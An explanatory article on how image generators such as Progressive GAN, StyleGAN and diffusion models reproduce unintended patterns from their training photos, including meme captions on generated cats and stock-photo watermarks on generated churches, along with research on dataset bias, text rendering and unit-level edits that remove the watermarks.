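# Captions, watermarks and whiskers: how image generators learn unintended regularities from their training pictures

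## How an image generator learns from a collection of pictures

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures after training on a collection of existing ones. Developers gather photographs, usually a great many from the internet, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its output resembles the collection. Nobody writes rules for what a cat or a church looks like. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the training pictures as samples from an unknown probability distribution, p_data, which gives high probability to common kinds of picture and low probability to rare ones. The goal of training is a model whose own distribution is as close to p_data as possible.

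To match its training collection closely, a generator has to reproduce everything the pictures contain. Photographs of cats also show sofas, watermarks and, if they come from the internet, joke captions in block capitals. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) reported an early case in which a generator drew random letters into its pictures of cats because its training photos included memes.

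### The two networks of a GAN

That cat generator was one half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a picture x and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that it came from the training collection rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues likened the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

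Training alternates between D and G. The procedure first draws a batch of training pictures and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D so that its output rises on the training pictures and falls on the generated ones. It then draws fresh latent codes and adjusts G so that D's output rises on the pictures G generates from them. Because D is differentiable, the procedure can calculate which small changes to a generated picture would raise D's output, and use the result to adjust G's parameters. G never receives a training picture as input, so all its information about the training pictures comes through D.

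In symbols, the two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average over training pictures in the left-hand term and over latent codes in the right-hand term. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues trained G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, because early in training D classifies G's crude output as fake with near certainty, and the original formula then gives G almost nothing to learn from.

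Suppose now that G stays fixed and its pictures follow a distribution p_g. At any one picture x, the discriminator's output contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the total. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) is largest at y = a / (a + b), so the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

When the discriminator is D*, the generator's cost is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. The cost is therefore lowest when p_g = p_data, and at that point D* is 1/2 for every picture.

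The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real GANs meet neither condition, and *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists the usual problems: training that never converges, generators that give the same output for many latent codes, and discriminators that become so accurate early in training that G gets no usable signal. A particular GAN may therefore not reach the optimum described by the theorem.

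### Captions on one picture in ten

An invented example shows what the objective asks for when the photos contain something unwanted. Say that 10% of the cat photos in a collection carry a caption, and that a half-trained generator puts captions on 1% of its cats. Say also that it has everything else right: its captioned pictures look just like the captioned photos, and its plain ones like the plain photos. All the other probabilities then cancel, and only the shares remain:

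- On captioned pictures, D* = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91.
- On plain pictures, D* = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

The cats are flawless in both groups, yet a caption nearly doubles the score. Since training moves G toward pictures with higher scores, captions become more common until they appear on 10% of the generated cats and both scores are 0.5. If the generator overshoots to 20%, D* falls to 0.33 on captioned pictures and rises to 0.53 on plain ones, so training makes captions less common again.

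The numbers in this arithmetic would be the same if the caption were replaced by a torn ear or a second cat. The objective includes only whole pictures and how probable they are, and has no term that distinguishes the pixels of the subject from those of text someone added later.

Labels give only limited help in separating a cat from the caption on its photo. In a class-conditional GAN, such as those in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026), both networks also receive a label c, and the target becomes the distribution of training pictures that carry that label. The label "cat" applies to the whole photo, including the caption. It could separate the two only if captioned photos had a different label from plain ones, which is rarely the case in collections scraped from the web.

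### Dataset bias, spurious regularities and shortcuts

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a collection of pictures and the part of the world that its makers want it to show. For example, 10% of the photos in a collection of cat pictures might have captions, which real cats don't have. The classic demonstration is *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), in which Torralba and Efros ran a test they called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve collections then popular in object recognition and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection a picture came from. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they cut out only the cars from five collections, a classifier named the right source for 61% of them, against 20% for guessing. One collection had more side views, for instance, and another had more racing cars.

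Torralba and Efros traced the bias partly to how people select pictures and partly to how they take them. In a Google image search for mugs, almost all the handles pointed right. They suggested mirroring the pictures as one remedy, but warned that this would also reverse any text.

Larger collections did not end the problem. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with modern networks and three huge web collections. Their network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% by guessing. As a control, they split a single collection into mock datasets, and the network learned no pattern that applied to new pictures. They also distinguish dataset bias from social bias. A set of indoor furniture photos can be almost free of prejudice and still be a very poor sample of the world.

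Some of what the networks had learned was invisible to people. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, showed that the collections differ in the original size of their pictures, and that shrinking everything to a common size leaves faint traces of interpolation. Classifiers could identify the dataset from such traces even in computer-made patterns with no recognisable content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the real photos by content alone, the groups matched the collections at a rate near chance. They concede that their measure of content, which comes from another neural network, may miss specialised differences, but the finding about resizing does not depend on that measure.

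The discriminator in a GAN plays Name That Dataset with two collections, the training photos and the generator's output. It can use any cue that a classifier could use to name a dataset, including traces of resizing. Training may therefore push the generator to reproduce marks that no person has noticed.

A spurious regularity is a pattern that is common in the training pictures but that the model's maker did not want the model to learn. The definition depends on the maker's intention, so captions would not count as spurious for someone building a meme generator. Spurious regularities can also arise without dataset bias. Cows stand on grass most of the time, so even a representative sample of cow photos would link cows with grass.

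A shortcut is a spurious regularity that a model relies on to do its task, so that it fails when the regularity is absent. The term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who illustrate it with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned their location and ignored their shape. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The shortcut therefore depended on the network as well as the data.

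An image generator can copy a pattern without relying on it. A generator that puts lettering on a tenth of its cats has copied the captions, but it may draw the other nine tenths well without them. A classifier that identifies cats by their captions relies on the captions and misses a cat that has none. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. A network that sorts pictures can use any feature that works on the training set and ignore the rest, whereas a network that learns to generate the data has to model every variation in them. Lettering on generated cats is therefore not by itself evidence of a shortcut. MIT Technology Review wrote that the machine had come to treat words as part of what it means to be a cat, which is a claim about reliance. Evidence for that claim would be lettering on every cat, or cats that become malformed when someone suppresses the lettering.

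The discriminator, however, is a classifier, and it can rely on a narrow set of cues. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, studied discriminators that read pictures through a pretrained vision network, with the features scrambled by a random mixing that stays the same throughout training. Picture quality improved quickly and then decayed. New classifiers fitted to the features were less able to distinguish real from generated pictures through the mixing used in training than through a fresh one. The generator had apparently corrected the flaws that were visible through the training mixing but not others. Drawing a new mixing every few thousand steps prevented the decay. The caption example assumes D*, and a real discriminator can differ considerably from it.

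### What can become of a pattern

The cases in later sections end in one of four ways. The percentages below are again invented.

| Outcome | Share of training pictures with the pattern | Share of generated pictures with it | D* on pictures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied in proportion | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated | 10% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Dropped | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Supplied by the network | 0% | 5% | 0.00 |

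Only copying in proportion agrees with the theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues. If one of the other outcomes persists in a GAN, something other than the ideal objective must be causing it, such as limited capacity, a weak discriminator or how someone samples from the finished model.

Exaggeration has a counterpart in classifiers, where Geirhos and colleagues use the term "bias amplification" for a machine making a human bias worse rather than just repeating it. Dropping happens easily in a GAN because G learns only from D's scores on the pictures G makes. If none of those pictures has a caption, G never receives the high score that a caption would bring. The penalty is also small. In the example, leaving out every caption raises the generator's loss by 0.07 from its minimum of −1.39, on a scale with a maximum of 0.

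Some patterns come from the network itself. De Mitri and colleagues describe the case of StyleGAN, a well-known family of GANs whose first version often produced blobs resembling drops of water. Its developers traced the blobs to a step inside the generator that rescales its internal signals, so cleaning the photos would not have helped. They rebuilt that step instead.

### Diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which in their basic form have no discriminator. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes two processes in these models. The forward process adds random noise to a training picture in small steps until no trace of the picture remains, and in the reverse process a neural network learns to remove the noise a little at a time. To draw a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with coarse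 structure emerging before fine detail. Text-to-image systems also give the network a written prompt, and often apply guidance, an adjustment during drawing that pulls the result closer to the prompt. The training target is still p_data. If a tenth of the cat photos have captions, a perfectly trained diffusion model without guidance will put captions on a tenth of its cats, because its training objective distinguishes lettering from fur no better than a GAN's does.

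### Where GANs and adversarial losses remain in use

*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion and its close relative flow matching as the dominant frameworks for images and other continuous data. GANs still have one clear advantage in speed, because the generator makes a picture in a single pass. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is how far generated images are from real ones in a classifier's feature space; lower is better. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, Hyun and colleagues reached 1.56 with a pure GAN in one pass. The best diffusion model in their comparison scored 1.13, but needed 250 steps with two network evaluations each. Park and colleagues have since reached 1.19 in one pass, with a model that first learns to reconstruct pictures and then learns to match their distribution.

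GANs are also used when few pictures are available. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) introduced R3GAN, a simpler GAN that trains more stably, and *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applied it to images of embryos.

Adversarial losses, which are training signals from a discriminator, are more widespread than full GANs. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main places where text-to-image systems use them. One is the decoder. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, and the decoder is a separate network that turns the result into pixels. Training the decoder against a discriminator keeps its output from blurring.

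Lin and colleagues also use a discriminator to correct finished diffusion models that draw pixels directly. Such models produce too little fine detail. In photographs the strength of detail falls off with its fineness at a rate of about 2.19, and in the output of a model called DeCo it fell off at 2.59. Further training with a discriminator brought the rate to 2.24 and improved FID from 33.3 to 28.6, compared with equally long training without one. The diffusion model had partly lost a regularity its makers wanted, the texture of real photographs, and the discriminator restored it. The same training gave no comparable gain in two models that work on compressed images.

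The other main point is distillation, in which a fast student model learns to do in one or a few steps what a slow diffusion model does in many. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) lists SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell as released examples. Li and colleagues turned two versions of Stable Diffusion into one-step generators using only an adversarial loss, and the students scored better on FID than the original models. *AAD-1* (2026) and *One-Forcing* (2026) discuss adversarial methods for fast video generation, and *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses one for sound.

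In all these systems, the result depends on which pictures the discriminator treats as real. Li and colleagues used actual images paired with their prompts. The method behind FLUX Schnell uses pictures made by the teacher model, so the student has to match the distribution of the teacher's output, including any lettering or watermarks. FLUX Schnell's developers have not disclosed which model was the teacher.

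## Captions on generated cats

The captioned cats that MIT Technology Review described in February 2018 probably came from Progressive GAN, a system that researchers at the chip company Nvidia had published four months earlier. The magazine did not name the generator, but it mentioned the cats just after discussing Nvidia's imaginary celebrities, which Progressive GAN had drawn. The samples published with that system also include a captioned cat.

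*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) describes the method. Training starts with pictures of 4 × 4 pixels, which show little more than patches of colour, then adds layers to both networks in stages, doubling the resolution each time. The networks learn the large-scale layout of a picture first and the fine detail last. Nvidia's team trained a separate network for each of the 30 categories of LSUN, a large set of internet photos sorted by scene and object. The cat network learned from 100,000 photos and generated pictures of 256 × 256 pixels.

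The paper never mentions captions, but readers noticed them. A blog summary with the same title as the paper (The Morning Paper, 2018) enlarged one generated cat that was plainly based on meme pictures. The cat looked good and the text was roughly where a caption belongs, but the text was not in any recognisable writing.

Nvidia's next generator, StyleGAN, did the same. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Its latent code adjusts the picture at every layer instead of entering only at the first. They trained it on human faces and on LSUN's bedrooms, cars and cats. Janelle Shane, a researcher who writes about the mistakes of neural networks, described the cats on her blog AI Weirdness in February 2019. Some had meme text in white block letters. Others had a misspelled version of the watermark used by Shutterstock,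 a stock-photo agency. Quite a lot looked like Grumpy Cat, a real cat whose downturned mouth had made her an online celebrity.

Only some of Shane's generated cats had lettering, so there is no sign that StyleGAN relied on the captions it had copied. Shane nevertheless wrote, much as MIT Technology Review had, that the generator treated block lettering as part of a cat.

### How captions got into LSUN

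Captioned cat photos were already a craze in April 2007, when Anil Dash's *Cats Can Has Grammar* set out their visual rules. The typeface had to be Impact, Arial Black or another plain sans serif, in white with a black outline. The outline keeps the words legible over any background, so memes share the same hard edge between black and white whatever the photo shows. The words usually run along the top or bottom of the frame, leaving the animal visible.

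Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) gathered the pictures for *LSUN* when such memes were widespread. They searched Google Images for each category name combined with adjectives from a list, and repeated the search for every three-day span since 2009. For dogs alone, this returned more than 111 million distinct URLs. They dropped pictures that were too small, which left about 60%, and then had to check which of the remaining pictures showed what they had searched for.

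No team could look at that many pictures, so Yu and colleagues combined human labels with a classifier:

1. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled a random sample from the pool, and a label counted only if two workers agreed.
2. A classifier learned from those labels and scored every picture in the pool.
3. Pictures above a high threshold, where 95% of the labelled examples were correct, went into the dataset. Pictures below a low threshold went out.
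4. The uncertain ones in between went back to step 1, until few enough remained for people to label them all.

On average, people labelled about one picture in 40.

The workers in this procedure saw one picture at a time with a question of the form "Is this a kitchen?" Their instructions also told them to reject cartoons, computer graphics, collages and "obtrusive text overlay", which Yu and colleagues defined as solid text that covers the object of interest. The typical cat meme complied with this rule because its words are at the edges and don't cover the cat. The usual explanation for the captions, that the procedure asked only whether a picture contained a cat, is therefore nearly right but omits the rule about text.

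Captions that broke the rule also had a fair chance of getting through. Each task contained 205 pictures, and workers normally finished it within five minutes, less than a second and a half per picture. The classifier then labelled most pictures without human review. When Yu and colleagues had trained experts check a sample from 11 object categories, about 90% of the labels were correct, and edited photos were among the main sources of error.

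The same procedure may account for Grumpy Cat. Yu and colleagues removed duplicate addresses but kept duplicate pictures, because finding them among tens of millions of images would have taken a lot of resources. The copies often differed in size, compression and cropping, and the team regarded these differences as natural variation. A photo posted on a thousand websites could therefore enter the pool many times. An animal's weight in such a collection depends on how often people publish its picture, and people published Grumpy Cat's often enough to give it a sizeable fraction of the weight of a whole breed.

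The resemblance is only one observer's impression. A badly drawn mouth can turn down by accident, and people are quick to see a familiar face. The standard check is to find the training photos closest to each generated picture. Nvidia's team did this for Progressive GAN's celebrities but published no such comparison for the cats.

### The missing count

Nobody seems to have published a count of the captioned photos in LSUN Cat. Yu and colleagues give none, and neither Nvidia paper mentions one. The category contains 1,657,266 pictures according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, but a random sample of a few thousand would be enough for a good estimate. There is no published count for the generated cats either, although Shane linked to a public set of 100,000 of them.

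Without both numbers, we cannot tell whether the GANs produced captions as often as they appeared in the training pictures, more often or less often. The sightings show only that some generated cats had captions.

Anyone counting the captions would also have to check how the pictures were sampled. Karras and colleagues used a "truncation trick" for the cats printed in their paper. It pulls the latent code part of the way toward the average code, which gives better-looking pictures with less variety. In *Self-Distilled StyleGAN*, Mokady, Cohen-Or and colleagues (2022) showed that truncation put greenish feathers on every bird in a collection of brightly coloured parrots, because the average parrot was green. If most cats in LSUN have no caption, truncation could make captions rarer in the samples than in the generator's full output.

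### Letters without words

The generators got much about captions right, including their colour, heavy strokes and position, but failed at spelling. The difference probably depends on how often each feature occurs in the training photos and how much of the picture it covers.

Almost every caption contains several vertical white strokes with black edges, each a few pixels wide. The network can draw a stroke by getting one small patch right, but a word extends over many such patches, and any particular word is rare. There are about 11.9 million possible strings of five capital letters, seven times the number of photos in LSUN Cat. The generator is penalized for a misspelling only if the discriminator can detect it. To do that, the discriminator would have to learn which few thousand of those strings are words, using examples that seldom repeat. Lolcat captions made this harder because they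 were misspelled on purpose, as in "I can has cheezeburger?".

The pictures were also small. According to the *LSUN* code repository, all images were shrunk to 256 pixels on the shorter side and compressed as JPEGs at quality 75. A line of twenty letters across 256 pixels leaves fewer than 13 pixels per letter, which is enough for a large caption, but fine print would have blurred.

An amateur experiment supports the rarity explanation. *Project Report* (2019) describes a version of Progressive GAN trained on scanned pages from marine biology publications. It produced convincing columns, headers and page numbers, but the text was a curly script that belonged to no language. The same person then applied the method to photographs of retinas, which had patient notes printed at a fixed position in the bottom right corner, often with the same words. The GAN produced English words indistinguishable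 from the real notes, and as the latent code changed gradually, the text changed abruptly from one word to another.

So a GAN of this type could spell if the words were few and always appeared in the same place. The evidence is informal, with no counts of correct words, and the book-page network was slimmed down, which its maker thought might be why its letters weren't quite English. StyleGAN, however, misspelled the Shutterstock watermark, even though that name has only one correct spelling. The watermark may have been rare in the cat photos, and a translucent mark that changes size and position is much harder to learn than a note in a fixed corner.

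A reader of The Morning Paper suggested a different cause, mirror augmentation, which enlarges a small collection of photos by adding left-right reversed copies. Progressive GAN's cat network used it, so its training photos showed many letters in both directions. This must have done some damage, since reversing a caption makes it gibberish, but it can't be the main cause. Karras and colleagues switched mirroring off for LSUN when they trained StyleGAN, and its captions were still garbled.

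The problem persisted when image generators moved from GANs to diffusion models. Early versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney wrote nonsense on road signs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, using artificial "texts" with a known rule. In one test, every training picture showed a row of 8 or 16 round brackets, with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right ones. The model learned to draw clear brackets almost at once. With 16 brackets, it obeyed the rule half the time, no better than chance, and never improved. With 8, it eventually began to reproduce rows from its training set, but a quarter of its output still broke the rule.

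A second test used four handwritten digits in a square, where the top two had to add up to the same number as the bottom two. Lu and colleagues held back 200 of the 670 valid combinations from training. A transformer, a network that can connect any part of a picture with any other, produced valid squares about 90% of the time. A U-Net, the older standard design for diffusion models, did so 20.6% of the time. With both models, nearly all the valid squares were combinations from the training set, and fewer than 0.5% of the pictures showed a valid combination that was not in it.

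Lu and colleagues also measured how much a network relies on a digit's own pixels, rather than the rest of the picture, when it removes noise from that digit. Their Local Dependency Ratio is the share of the output's sensitivity, computed from squared gradients, that stays within the digit's own region. For the U-Net, the ratio stayed above 0.75 out of a possible 1 throughout training, so the network drew each digit largely independently of the other three. For the transformer, it started high and then fell as the share of valid squares rose. The transformer could have used the whole picture from the start, so Lu and colleagues attribute the reliance on local pixels to the training process rather than to a limit of the design.

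The bracket rule is harder to learn than English spelling, where even pairs of letters show patterns, such as the U that nearly always follows a Q. In a valid row of eight brackets, any seven look completely random, and the rule shows only in all eight together. The bracket results also came from diffusion models, which have no discriminator. Still, they look very much like the cat captions, with well-formed symbols drawn more or less independently and in a meaningless order.

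### Cats against faces

StyleGAN's human faces were good enough to make the news, but its cats had extra legs and bent bodies. Shane concluded that the difference was "all in the training data". Some of the cat photos included people, so the cat network occasionally drew a person too. She argued from the fact that these people were even worse than its cats, although the same design drew people very well when trained on portraits.

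That comparison rules out the network design as the main cause. Less training isn't the cause either, since Karras and colleagues trained the cat network on 70 million images, counting repeats, and the face network on 25 million. That leaves the data, but the two collections differ in several ways.

The faces came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, or FFHQ, which Nvidia built for the purpose. It has only 70,000 pictures, less than a twentieth of LSUN Cat. Nvidia's *Flickr-Faces-HQ* page says that software aligned and cropped every photo, automatic filters pruned the set, and Mechanical Turk workers helped remove the remaining statues, paintings and photos of photos. Each picture therefore shows one upright face, in the middle and at about the same size. In Live Science's *AI Sucks at Making Adorable Cat Photos*, Shane also pointed out that the cats, by contrast, were in close-up or far away, curled up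 or upside down, alone or in groups.

FFHQ was therefore both cleaner and less varied than LSUN Cat. Karras and colleagues blamed variety, calling cats a difficult dataset because of the range of "poses, zoom levels, and backgrounds". Their own scores give some support to this. All three LSUN categories came through the same search and the same hurried labelling, with very different results:

| Training pictures | StyleGAN's FID (lower is better) |
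|---|---|
| LSUN Bedroom | 2.65 |
| LSUN Car | 3.27 |
| FFHQ faces | 4.40 |
| LSUN Cat | 8.53 |

If careless collection were the main problem, the generated bedrooms should have scored badly too. But cats vary more in pose than bedrooms or cars do, which may also affect the scores. FID scores from different collections are only roughly comparable, because each measures the distance to its own training photos, and the resolutions differed. Karras and colleagues also noted severe compression damage in many of the generated bedrooms, which the network had copied from the photos. Copying such faults from the training set, including captions, can improve a generator's FID.

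Mokady and colleagues came closer to separating the two causes. They collected raw internet photos of dogs, elephants, parrots and other subjects, which included sculptures, stray humans and text. They trained a StyleGAN2 generator, together with a second network that found each photo's latent code, and tested how well the pair could reconstruct each training picture. They then discarded the pictures that were reconstructed badly and trained a new generator on the rest. Its pictures were clearly better, but the cleaned collections still had a wide range of poses and zooms. Handling these required a form of truncation toward several typical pictures instead of one overall average. The filter removes whatever the generator reconstructs poorly, which may include unusual poses as well as captions, so it doesn't cleanly test either cause.

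Shane later tried the opposite extreme and trained StyleGAN2 on photos of her own cat. The network had already learned to draw human faces, which helped. On AI Weirdness she reported that the results were good apart from some odd whiskers, and best for the pose the cat had held most often.

Shane was right if "training data" includes how many shapes a cat can take. But the captions and the bad anatomy probably have different causes. Better curation would have removed the captions, and cropping each picture tightly around the cat's face would have cut off most of them without anyone having to inspect the pictures. Cropping would also have removed the legs, so the network still would not have learned where they go.

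### How image models learned to spell

Current image models spell short texts almost perfectly. Researchers measure this by asking a model for a picture with specific words in it and having software read the result. In CVTG-2K, a set of 2,000 English prompts, each picture must contain two to five separate pieces of text, and the score is the share of words that come out right. LongText-Bench uses longer passages in English and Chinese. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the report on a model of that name, gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

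| Model | CVTG-2K | LongText-Bench, English | LongText-Bench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | – | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.857 | 0.956 | 0.619 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.829 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | 0.922 | 0.982 | 0.980 |

Janus-Pro, from early 2025, rendered text about as poorly as StyleGAN. A model with a fully open training recipe can also spell well, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports a score of 0.875 on CVTG-2K for one. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) points out that LongText-Bench mostly tests passages of under 100 characters, though these are still longer than a cat meme needs.

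The task has changed since the GANs, which received only random numbers and had to make up a caption. Lu and colleagues' models also had no prompt and had to learn the rule from pictures alone. A text-to-image model receives the words in its prompt and only has to draw them, so the benchmarks don't show whether a modern model would invent a correctly spelled caption on its own.

The networks also grew. StyleGAN's generator had 26.2 million parameters, and Qwen-Image has 27 billion, about a thousand times as many. A large network can memorise a great deal, and memorising is nearly enough for spelling. Repeating combinations from the training set counted as failure in the digit test, but a model that has memorised how every common word looks can spell. Size isn't the only factor, since the smaller version of HiDream-O1-Image has 8 billion parameters and beats Qwen-Image on LongText-Bench in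 both languages. Its developers credit a design that draws pixels directly, without first compressing the picture and losing fine detail. That probably helps, but Qwen-Image compresses its pictures and still scores about 0.94.

Models still differ on longer and denser text. In April, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) called text the weakest single skill of nearly all the models it covered. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that errors grew with the length of the text. It also found that one version of GPT's image model got most characters right but misspelled many words, since one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. *UltraText Bench* (2026), from October, tests items such as receipts and forms at increasing levels of difficulty. A newer version of Qwen-Image scored 86.50 out of 100 at the first level and 42.86 at the third, while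 GPT Image 2 scored near the top of the scale at every level, in English and Chinese.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a less favorable example, in which GPT Image 2 makes frequent mistakes in a long Chinese text that Qwen's own new model renders almost without error. Because this is a single example from a competitor, the UltraText Bench scores are better evidence.

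## Watermarks on generated churches

Researchers at MIT and Adobe studied a church generator made by training StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, on LSUN's 126,000 outdoor church photos. Some of its pictures had translucent lettering across the middle or a line of text along the bottom, much like the marks that stock-photo agencies put on their previews. The researchers found a place in the network that controlled the lettering and changed the weights there until the lettering stopped appearing.

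Their starting point was a method from 2018 that links small parts of a generator to the things it draws.

### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied Progressive GANs trained on LSUN's rooms and churches. Each layer of such a generator outputs a stack of coarse grids of numbers, and each grid is one unit. The fourth layer has 512 of them. A unit's values are high in some parts of the picture and low in others, so one can ask whether the high parts coincide with a particular kind of object. The procedure has three steps:

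1. Generate many pictures and run a segmentation network on them, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the picture and keep the places where its value is above a threshold.
3. Divide the area where the unit and the object overlap by the area that either of them covers, using averages over many latent codes.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a table covers 120 and 60 pixels are in both, the IoU is 60 / 160, or about 0.38. For each pair of unit and object, Bau and colleagues used separate pictures to choose the threshold that made the unit's map most informative about the object.

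In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Thirty other units in its layer also matched tables or parts of them. In a living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects. Layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 on the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

This method can only find things that the segmentation network can label. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues paid people to describe what each of the 512 units in the living-room generator's fourth layer responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The software had a confident label for 154 of these and none for the other 47. One unit without a label responded to letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of a picture.

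Living rooms don't have white bars, so the bars are a spurious regularity. They presumably come from wide photos padded to fit a taller frame. People spotted the unit that matched them at once, but the automatic procedure had no category for it. The same could easily happen with other spurious regularities, because lists of objects contain what people expect to see in a scene. Bau and colleagues did not report switching this unit off, so we don't know whether it produced the bars.

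### Switching units off and on

A unit that is active wherever there is a tree may have no influence on the layers that draw the tree. To test for influence, Bau and colleagues changed the units directly. They set a group of units to zero, which should remove the object if the group causes it, or forced them to the value they usually have where the object is present, which should add it. The average causal effect is the difference between the two outcomes:

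ACE = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, and s is 1 at a pixel where the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere. E is an average over latent codes and locations. If trees covered 30% of the tested locations with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect would be 0.25. Bau and colleagues also divided by how common the object normally is, to compare rare objects with common ones.

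Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test individually. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how strongly they changed it. They adjusted all the settings together by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, penalizing large values, and kept the 20 units with the highest settings.

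The researchers also used the method to repair a generator. For each unit, they looked at the ten pictures from a sample of 1,000 that activated it most, and flagged the unit if those pictures had obvious flaws. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes. Switching them off cut FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time.

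These scores come from 10,000 generated pictures that strongly activated the flagged units, so the gain on the generator's ordinary output would be smaller. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, gives different scores, 52.87 before and 32.11 after, but the relative drop is similar.

Unlike watermarks, which are in the training photos, flaws such as smeared walls presumably come from the network itself. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, examined such flaws in Progressive GANs that generate churches, bedrooms and celebrity faces. By their criteria, 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms were flawed. The discriminator was little help in finding the flaws because its scores for flawed and normal faces overlapped.

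Tousi and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-labelled pictures instead, used it to outline the flawed regions, and ranked units by their overlap with those regions. They found that many units shared the same flaw. On one church, switching off the 20 highest-ranked units left an error in the texture, but switching off 15 units picked by hand for that error removed it. In another picture, switching off more units shrank a stain in the sky but made the trees and the church below it worse.

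Their best method turned units down across several layers in sequence. On 1,000 flawed churches, it cut FID from 46.95 to 23.96, close to the 22.37 of normal churches. Human raters judged about half of the repaired pictures normal. On some faces with a flawed background, the repair also removed the person's glasses. Tousi and colleagues suspected that their classifier had learned something undesirable, so the repair method may itself have relied on a spurious regularity.

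### Counting the watermarks

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared unit ablation with a new kind of edit on the generated churches. In 1,000 pictures from the unmodified StyleGAN2, they counted 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Between 6.4% and 9% of the pictures had a watermark, depending on how many had one in both places.

As with the cat captions, there is no count for the training photos to compare this with. Bau and colleagues also used truncation, which may have changed the share.

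To find the units responsible for the watermarks, the researchers outlined the watermark text in ten generated pictures. They then ranked the units by how active each was inside the outlines, relative to its usual variation, and switched off the top 30 or the top 60.

| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units switched off | 0 | 6 |
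| 60 units switched off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one weight change | 0 | 0 |

Turning off 30 units removed the text in the middle of the images but not the text at the bottom. Turning off 60 hardly helped and began to alter the churches. The rank-one change, which adjusts the weights of one layer in a single pattern, removed the text in both places with little visible effect on the rest of the picture.

Finding none in 1,000 pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and the gap between 4 and 0 could be chance. The stronger argument for the rank-one change is that it did less damage, though the evidence for that is example pictures rather than a measurement.

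### A layer as a memory

The rank-one change comes from treating a layer of the generator as an associative memory, an old idea in neural network research. A memory of this kind stores pairs of a key k and a value v, and multiplying the key by a matrix W retrieves the value:

v = Wk

In a generator, the key is the list of unit values at one location, which describes what is there, such as the edge of a roof or a patch of sky. The value is the small patch of output the layer produces around that location. In one example from Bau and colleagues, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 2,304 (256 channels in a 3 × 3 patch), so W has about 1.2 million weights.

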